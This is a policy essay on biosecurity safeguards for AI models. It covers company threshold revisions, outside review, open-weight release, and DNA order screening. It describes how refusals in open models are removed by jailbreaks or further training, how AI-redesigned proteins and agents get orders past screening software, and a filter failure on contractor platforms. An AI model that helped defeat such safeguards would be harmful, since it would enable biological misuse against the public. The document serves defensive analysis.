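Developers don't yet have shared tests for safeguards. Even capability evaluations, which are more mature, are hard to compare. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each report included useful details that the others left out.

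Safeguards are even harder to test because attackers adapt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not claim that any combination of mitigations works best, because how to measure resistance to new attacks is still being researched. Without an agreed test, people share concerns informally. According to SecureBio, after Fable's release government officials feared that people could bypass its safeguards and access its hacking abilities, and they had no established process for dealing with this.

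Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed list of the requests that a filter misses would help attackers, and the full text of a shared test would let developers train their filters on the answers. Companies could publish false-positive rates, coverage figures and response times now, since these create neither problem. To measure robustness, an independent body could keep the test questions secret, run them on every company's products and publish only the scores. Epoch AI doubted that protecting hazardous information fully explained how little companies revealed about their capability evaluations, and the same doubt seems reasonable for information about safeguards.

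Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about safeguard failures. Anthropic said it disclosed its own partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps, but The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable. Ranking companies by the number of failures they had admitted would put Anthropic near the bottom, whether or not its safeguards were worse. Unless the law requires disclosure, a company that looks hard for gaps and reports them may end up worse off than one that does not.

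Thorough testing takes a lot of expert work. Suppose a company sells a model through four products with three access tiers each, and wants separate results for five categories of biological risk. With 500 dangerous test requests per category, experts would have to write 2,500 requests, and the company would have to run each one in 12 configurations, or 30,000 runs in total. Software can easily do the runs, but few people are qualified to write the requests. They would also have to keep writing new ones, because a filter trained on old test requests will do better on them than on a real attacker's.

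Checking coverage costs much less. Each day, a developer can use every route to the model to send a harmless request that its filter should always block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. The check has to look at the answer itself rather than rely on records, because on Anthropic's contractor platforms the records had failed along with the filter. The check needs no biologists and reveals nothing useful to an attacker. If Anthropic had run one on those platforms, it could have found the gap on the first day.

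## How companies revise their own thresholds and commitments

A developer has to repair a filter that fails, but evidence can also show that the rule behind the filter is wrong. A threshold may describe a kind of help that adds little danger, or a promised safeguard may no longer stop anyone. A company that kept such a rule just to be consistent would protect people badly.

Companies learn most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, which is also when honouring it becomes burdensome. Honest and self-serving revisions are therefore likely to come at the same time and with similar explanations. Anthropic's policy is a good case for trying to tell them apart because the company has dated and explained each revision.

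### Nine versions in under three years

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from 2026.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | AI safety levels; a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Thresholds separate from safeguards; no fixed tests or sixfold buffer; up to six months between rounds of testing, instead of three |
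| March 2025 | 2.1 | A higher weapons threshold; no more promise to define each level before reaching the one below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | More kinds of insider outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Company plans separate from advice to the industry; Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | A clearer freedom to pause; power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
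| May 2026 | 3.3 | New wording for CB-2 |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Fewer staff with access to unredacted reports; a duty to disclose redactions |

The 2024 revision followed a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter cycle forced staff to test often instead of testing well. That is plausible, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the interval needed to be three months longer.

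Anthropic made two of its 2025 changes shortly before they affected its obligations for Claude Opus 4. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Within two months it was applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, and the old promise would have required it to have tests for the next level. The second change, which excluded more insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover, took effect about a week before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had an argument for this change too, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

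The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Under the previous version, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. The new version replaced these conditions with plans, recommendations and published arguments, and dropped the general promise to pause.

Anthropic explained the rewrite by comparing the policy's results with what it had hoped for. The policy had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen because the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Politicians had also become less interested in safety rules, and some of the protections for higher levels looked impossible for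 one company to build alone.

Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so leniently that compliance was easy. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. That counts in its favour, since weakening the policy quietly would have attracted less criticism than doing so openly. The rewrite still removed the commitment that was likely to burden the company most.

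### How CB-2 changed

CB-1 has kept its wording through the latest revisions. The threshold above it has changed twice since Anthropic introduced one in March 2025.

| | March 2025 | February 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "substantially uplift" weapons development | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
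| Who benefits | "moderately resourced state programs" | For example, teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |
| Possible harm | No comparison with COVID-19 | Far beyond COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

The May revision made the threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. The model now has to replace a specialist, rather than help a team that may already have one, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Four hypothetical models show the combined effect.

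| Imaginary model | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly helps a team of experts make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Greatly helps a team of experts make a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Replaces the missing specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Replaces the missing specialist for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed |

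The change in the first row is the worrying one, because expert teams are the most likely to succeed with a novel weapon. Mowshowitz accepted that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worried about a threshold that covers nothing else. The change in the third row is an improvement, because a new disease as harmful as COVID-19 would be a catastrophe.

Mythos 5 is the actual model that the revision most likely left out. Anthropic thought it could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon and make success more likely, which sounds much like significant help. The Next Web noted that the August Risk Report made the same distinction for Anthropic's models generally, saying that they might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and perhaps Opus 5 could be in the same position.

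None of this proves that Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. That wording also left Anthropic room for judgement. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary by hugobowne, the company found that Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time but still placed it below CB-2 before the revision. Anthropic has so far judged every model to be below the newly worded threshold too.

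If Anthropic had classified Mythos 5 as over the CB-2 threshold, its public filter might have been no different, since the one it applied was already much wider. The bigger consequence would have been that Anthropic had to explain publicly, in its next Risk Report, why a model past CB-2 had only ASL-3 security. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for any threshold it has crossed, and those for CB-2 include security at roughly RAND's SL4.

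### Risk Reports and the procedure for changing the rules

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models that were public on a given date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For each kind of threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, states whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify the risk.

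Anthropic must also list important ways its safeguards have departed from those described in the previous report. It may change a safeguard it has described, provided that it records the change, generally in the next report, and tries to prevent lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. A reader who relies on a description in August may therefore not learn until the following February that it is out of date.

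If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis without waiting for its next report. For models that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to do this. The internal rule covers only the dangers of misbehaving AI and automated research, so an internal model that was much better at biology would not trigger it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web noted that Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Keeping a model internal lowers the risk of misuse, though the contractor gap showed that "internal" access can include many people.

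Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy only if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice and has no formal chance to comment.

Once a change is made, Anthropic documents it well. It keeps old versions online, and for most of the smaller updates it also publishes a marked-up copy showing every altered word. Its change log can be terse, however. There, Anthropic explains the CB-2 revision only by saying that it would "better track the threat model of concern", and readers have to compare the two versions to learn that one half of the threshold became stricter and the other looser. The August Risk Report discusses the change, but it came out 11 weeks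 after the new wording took effect.

### When outsiders have to check

A Risk Report needs outside review if the trust asks for it. Otherwise, it needs review only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions from the public version.

Crossing the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold isn't enough to trigger outside review. Anthropic treats automated AI research as the more general danger because it could make every other threat develop very quickly. It also calls outside review an experiment, in a field with no established reviewers. Those are reasons to limit review at first, but they don't explain why biology should come later. Anthropic can redact details that would help an attacker, and biology has many of them, so the public especially depends on a reviewer who can read the full text.

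In November 2026, Anthropic came close to triggering the rule. In a securities filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argued that both statements could be true because the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

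The policy allows a finding of this kind, since it counts the threshold as met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. But the review rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Read literally, the November statement does not require a review while Mythos 5.2 remains below it. The wording is awkward because the pace of a company's research isn't a property of any one model, and someone could reasonably argue that models produced at the faster pace should count as having crossed. Anthropic's summary of its plans for this threshold also includes Risk Reports with outside review, and doesn't mention redactions.

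The question will probably come up again soon, because the next report is due by mid-February 2027. If that report covers a model that Anthropic places over the AI research threshold, and the public version is heavily redacted, outsiders will have to review the whole report, including the sections on biology. A finding about biological weapons can't trigger such a review.

The trust must approve the reviewers for a compulsory review, and they can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, apart from material Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential details. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. It sends them the report up to a week after sending it to the board, so the review may arrive after the decision it concerns.

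In a voluntary review, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

On the biological side, SecureBio has written an outside report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside assessment that criticised Anthropic's reliance on small expert panels, cites SecureBio's report in its call for an independent verdict on that model. SecureBio's involvement shows that a qualified biological reviewer exists, which weakens one excuse for leaving biology out of the compulsory rule. But a review tied to Risk Reports can easily miss a newly launched model. Anthropic published its second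 Risk Report in August, then released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### When a company points to its rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy rejected marginal risk as an excuse for weak safeguards, but the current one permits the argument under certain conditions. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Even where its marginal contribution is small, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

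The reversal is slightly less sharp than it looks, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Companies have a serious argument for considering their rivals' safeguards when they revise their own. If one company holds back a model while others release equally capable ones with weaker protections, a determined attacker will use those instead. The careful company loses customers, influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

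The argument against judging safeguards by marginal risk is that small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and attackers using them cause 100 expected deaths a year, split evenly between the two models. If one company adds a perfect filter and 80% of its attackers switch to the other model, expected deaths fall only to 90. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own filter would prevent only 10 deaths, even though filters at both would prevent all 100. The two companies' marginal figures add up to 20 deaths, and neither company takes responsibility for the other 80.

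One concern in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is that other companies will use the February rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own rules. They can now cite Anthropic, the developer that did the most to establish such rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in a capability area if another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

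These conditions stop OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than those of the competitor it cites, but they allow it to weaken them almost to that level. If OpenAI blocked 97% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. The requirement not to raise overall risk should rule out a cut that large, but OpenAI would estimate that risk itself, and the estimate would depend on how many attackers had already moved to the rival.

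Anthropic's clauses about competitors mostly call for it to raise its standards. It promises to match rivals that can make strong safety arguments for their most capable models, and to delay its own models until it can. Both this promise and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead depend on the AI research threshold. A weaker clause also covers biology. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release. Anthropic needs to know what its rivals are doing to apply any of these clauses, and it concedes that it often won't.

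Companies can still hold back when no clause requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, one leading developer's restraint matters more than the pessimistic version of the marginal-risk argument implies. But Anthropic's policy sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause, so outsiders can't hold the company to the pause as they could have held it to the old promise.

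### Three tests for a revision

Outsiders can't see a company's motives for revising a threshold, but they can check whether it announced the change before the result affected by it. Anthropic's new CB-2 wording took effect two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and two weeks before the one for Mythos 5. Expert exercises take time to organise and grade, so Anthropic probably knew a good deal about Mythos 5 by then. A revision would be more credible if the company settled the wording before it began testing the model.

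Anthropic did better with a goal for testing its biological classifiers. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses as all its bug bounty participants combined, and described how it would judge success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it then compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic judged its own result, but it had set the standard beforehand, and the original wording is still online beside the result.

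Another check is whether a company's revisions tighten its rules as well as loosen them. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make a rule too strict or too loose, five corrections in a row would all loosen it only about 3% of the time. This comparison is unfair to companies whose rules start out deliberately cautious, as the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines did, because real learning will then mostly loosen the rules. The CB-2 revision passes on paper because it widened one half of the threshold, but only the narrower half has made a difference in practice so far. The AI research threshold is better evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the company narrowed the definition in July and still declared in November that it had met it.

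Mowshowitz thinks companies should need a stronger justification for changing their rules when a release is pending. He accepts that they must sometimes relax their rules, because they won't adopt strict ones if they can never loosen them. But he wants companies to follow a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real disadvantage for doing so. He now expects leading developers to rewrite a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to act on a real danger even if their thresholds don't cover it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way, but the approach relies much more on their judgement than on their written commitments.

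The last check, and the easiest for a company to pass, is whether it still reports results against the old standard. The August Risk Report did so in part, by acknowledging that Anthropic's models might give attackers significant uplift. It did not state whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2 as worded in February, which would have taken one more paragraph. In the first two reports after any revision, a company could give results under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see which models, if any, the change had reclassified.

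## Open-weight models and defences outside the model

A company that rewrites a threshold or retrains a filter can apply the change to every model it runs on its own servers. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't apply the change to the copies people run on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that these people can also get past the built-in safeguards with jailbreaks or further training.

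Open weights have advantages for biologists. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it to stay the same. A laboratory with its own copy of a model also keeps access when a government imposes export controls, which caused users of Mythos 5 to lose theirs. But an attacker with a copy keeps access too, because nobody can withdraw it.

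### One decision instead of a cycle

A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it and correct mistakes, but one that publishes the weights has to judge the risks correctly before release. Suppose a developer misjudges a model that adds $100 million of expected harm a year. If it hosts the model and fixes the problem after three months, the expected harm is $25 million. If it has published the weights, and they remain an attacker's best option for two years, the expected harm is $200 million.

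A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also has to allow for what other people will do to the model later. They may train it on new material, connect it to better search tools, or learn to use it well. A test on release day therefore gives only a lower limit on what the model will eventually help people do. A sensible developer would stay further below a threshold with an open-weight model than with a hosted one, but it is hard to know how much further. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't predict its own next model with confidence, and it is harder to predict what thousands of strangers will do with a published one.

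### How long open models take to catch up

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so the first measurement of a dangerous ability in a closed model is a warning to strengthen other defences before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured open models' lag behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI made a similar estimate with its own index. AISI has measured the lag in hacking ability, and so has Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

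| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

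People had less than 93 days to prepare for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka counted back from 3 December, but Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, had published the weights on 4 November. That was only 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and judged that the underlying model was near CB-2. Going by Raschka's dates, an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed Fable 5's general score within 148 days. This doesn't show that Kimi is as good at biology, but if biology capabilities kept pace with general ones, an open-weight model might match Fable 5 in biology just as quickly.

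Developers could give more warning by sharing results before a launch. A company may know for weeks that its unreleased model has a new ability, while the people who would have to strengthen other defences find out on release day.

### Why biology may not follow the general lag

Different tests give different lags. The two hacking estimates are mostly longer than the general ones, and AISI warned against generalising from its results to other abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or accidentally train on the answers. Since biosecurity testers tend to keep their most sensitive questions private, an estimate based on public scores could understate the lag in biology.

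The little direct evidence on biology is from 2025. OpenAI trained a private copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse. On a set of SecureBio's tests, the copy scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss. This is only one comparison between two models from the same company, and a company can presumably match its own earlier model more easily than a rival's.

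For most users, open-weight models' lag in available help could be much shorter than their lag in ability. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, so most people can't get its best answers on the riskiest subjects. An open-weight model only has to beat the answers the closed service will give the public. In the bede.im comparison, unmodified open-weight models beat Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer.

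It is also unclear when to start counting the lag between closed and open models. SecureBio notes that a model good at hacking can attack computer systems directly, whereas biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. It expects biological danger to grow gradually rather than appear at a clear threshold. If experts can't agree when closed models crossed CB-2, they can't say how many months remain before open models do. A prudent government would plan for the shorter estimates, perhaps two to four months.

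### Testing a version trained for misuse

Counting refusals is a poor test of an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used a better test, training private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

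Further training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without damaging its general ability. The researchers then trained it on biology tasks and gave it access to the web. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It remained below the expert standard at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded the misuse-trained gpt-oss was also below that threshold.

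Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the open-weight models people could already download. On most tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with web access, by about three to five points. The researchers had not trained the rival models for misuse, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

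The test may also have understated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had only a small collection of specialist training material and used fairly simple tools. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might try to replace, and they could not test techniques that had yet to be invented. But assembling even their training material took more expertise than a novice has, so the result may be a reasonable upper limit on what novices could get from the model in 2025.

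I think other open-weight developers should copy the method, because it tests the model attackers could make instead of the one the developer ships. A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford a test on this scale. But the test is useful only if the company is prepared to keep the weights private when the result is bad. A developer can release a hosted model at High with filters and monitoring, but can't enforce those protections once the weights are public.

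Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open models could reach High in small steps. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach it if progress continued at the same pace.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A user can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but has to supply any knowledge the model never learned. The choice of training data is therefore one of the few safeguards that might still work after the model's weights are published.

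For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and separately cut several ordinary biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the ordinary biology data seems to have done little to improve safety. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker might also gain little by adding that data back. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of removing the hazardous material altogether.

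O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Larger models might also infer some of the missing information from the rest of their training data.

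Filtering looks weaker for specialised biological tools, many of which are open. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests showing that harmful knowledge may persist inside such a model and that people can recover it with common techniques. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data are public and the model is open, excluding data slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Undoing the exclusion used to take time and experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are reducing the need for both.

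Some developers of biological tools avoid this problem by offering the tools through a website and keeping the weights private. NTI (2026) describes this as a middle course between open and closed release. Another option is to restrict the data. A RAND report from August recommends protecting some biological tools and datasets (summarised in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so restrictions would mainly affect universities and public databases, and could slow research there.

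### What open-weight developers do about biology now

Refusal training in open-weight models is weak even before anyone tampers with it. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 expert-written prompts. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so open-weight developers could probably train their models to refuse more without inconveniencing many people. This training would stop casual misuse, but not an attacker willing to retrain the model.

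Moonshot has done more about hacking. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material at two stages of training and measured the effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released version. The reduction was modest, and the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Publishing both numbers was still useful because it let outsiders see how little the removal had achieved. Moonshot's published comparison did not cover biology.

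Government testers have had a similar focus. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation of the previous Kimi model. Moonshot launched that model on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The interval for K3.1 Pro was also 11 days, which is shorter than the 18 days SecureBio needed for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders who also had to train a version for misuse would need even longer.

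A developer could solve this by hosting a new model behind filters for a few months and publishing the weights only after outsiders had tested it. Moonshot already has a rule that depends on timing. It says it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Applied to biology, that rule would overlook the filters on the closed models' most dangerous answers. Because of those filters, an equally able open model would offer the public something new even if it arrived a year later.

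### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an open-weight model may still need to buy DNA, which many laboratories order from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Staff review suspicious orders and can refuse them.

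Screening orders is the most important defence outside the model because it works equally well whether a person used a closed model, an open one, a stolen one or none at all. Strict rules for orders also don't affect people who only ask questions, such as a student who wants to understand a virus.

The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group had to determine what people were ordering and with what intent. It had more expertise on the first question and built lists and screening methods for it, but did much less on the second. He now thinks the group should have included people who understood logistics and the relationship between sellers and customers.

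That imbalance is still a weakness. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, which makes it harder to judge an order by its contents alone. Checking who the customer is therefore becomes more valuable, but Anthropic's misuse cases showed that a real scientist at a real institution may still be doing worrying work.

### How Microsoft found and repaired a gap

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began investigating whether AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the sequences through four screening programs but did not make any of the proteins.

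The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers kept this private, telling only people who could act on it, including the software's developers, DNA suppliers and US officials. The developers wrote patches, and the patched programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the originals. The researchers published their findings only after suppliers had a patch available, and put the most sensitive data under controlled access.

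AI companies try to follow the same cycle with their filters, and here it worked across several competing organisations without anyone having to wait for an attack or a new law. The case also shows why the maintainers of a defence need to keep control of it. The maintainers here could update their screening software, but Microsoft could not have recalled the design tools because people already had copies.

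The 97% figure covers the versions predicted to be most likely to work, but nobody checked that prediction in a laboratory for these proteins. The remaining 3% may include harmless sequences, and the programs may do worse against design tools that came out after the test. The repair took roughly ten months, which is longer than any of the late-2026 estimates of the lag between closed and open models. A similar project that started when a closed model first showed a new ability might therefore finish after an open model had caught up.

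### Where the screening rules stand

Even good screening software works only at the suppliers that use it. Suppose companies that handle 80% of orders screen them and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop about 78% of their orders. But attackers have good reason to seek out suppliers that don't screen, so the true figure could be far lower. This is the main argument for making screening compulsory everywhere, and governments have moved slowly towards such a requirement.

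The 2010 US guidance was voluntary, and You wrote in October 2026 that its basic approach still stands. A 2024 White House framework went further, telling researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. But funding conditions don't bind private buyers. On 4 February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would put screening requirements into law. In its spring review, NTI called the bill's introduction the most significant policy development.

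**European Union.** The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require suppliers of certain sensitive products, including some synthetic DNA, to check orders and customers. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text.

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024. It recommends that suppliers check both sequences and customers, but compliance is voluntary.

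### Whether to move effort outside the model

SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download capable, permissive ones. If that is right, extra money may do more good spent on screening than on a closed model's filter. However, the large reduction in risk that experts expected in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey depended on both model safeguards and screening.

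Righetti estimated that a highly capable model without safeguards, roughly the position of an open-weight model, would raise yearly risk sevenfold. To cancel that rise, screening alone would have to stop six out of every seven attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 86%. Software that caught 97% of the dangerous orders it screened would have to screen about 88% of all dangerous orders. Righetti's baseline already allowed for suppliers' existing checks, so the whole reduction would have to come from improvements on current practice. The calculation also assumes that every attack depends on an order that a supplier could refuse, which is too optimistic.

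AI is also making DNA screening harder, because agents are already good at getting orders past it. Screening companies will need regular access to the best models to keep up, and few have an AI company's resources.

These gaps are a reason to build several defences outside the model. The nine measures in RAND's report include control of materials, early detection of misuse and better preparation for outbreaks. RAND regards preparation partly as a deterrent. An attacker has less to gain from starting an epidemic that doctors would spot and contain quickly. Preparation also helps against natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if the AI threat proves smaller than people fear.

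Filters on closed models are still worth having despite the existence of open-weight models. While open models lag behind, those filters cover the most capable systems that anyone can use, and they give everyone else time to prepare. Companies and governments have no firm arrangement for using that time. One remedy would be an if-then commitment: if a closed model does markedly better than its predecessors at designing proteins or defeating DNA screening, its developer would give screening companies supervised access within days, before the public launch. The screening companies could then begin the ten months of repairs while filters still restricted use of the new ability.

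## How laws and public rules keep up with new evidence

A company can rewrite its safety policy whenever its board agrees, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A law is harder to abandon when it becomes inconvenient, which is a good reason to have one, but it is also harder to correct. If legislators in 2024 had written a particular biology test or passing score into a statute, that test or score would probably be out of date by now. Legislators who expect to get some details wrong can decide in advance how to change them.

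### Five ways to build change into a rule

| Design | What starts a change | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The calendar | The date may come too late, or officials may miss it | US air pollution standards, every five years |
| Triggered review | An event or a finding | Someone has to notice the event and report it | US air accident investigations |
| Expiry clause | The rule lapses unless legislators renew it | Deadlock can end a rule that still works | A proposed three-year bar on state AI laws |
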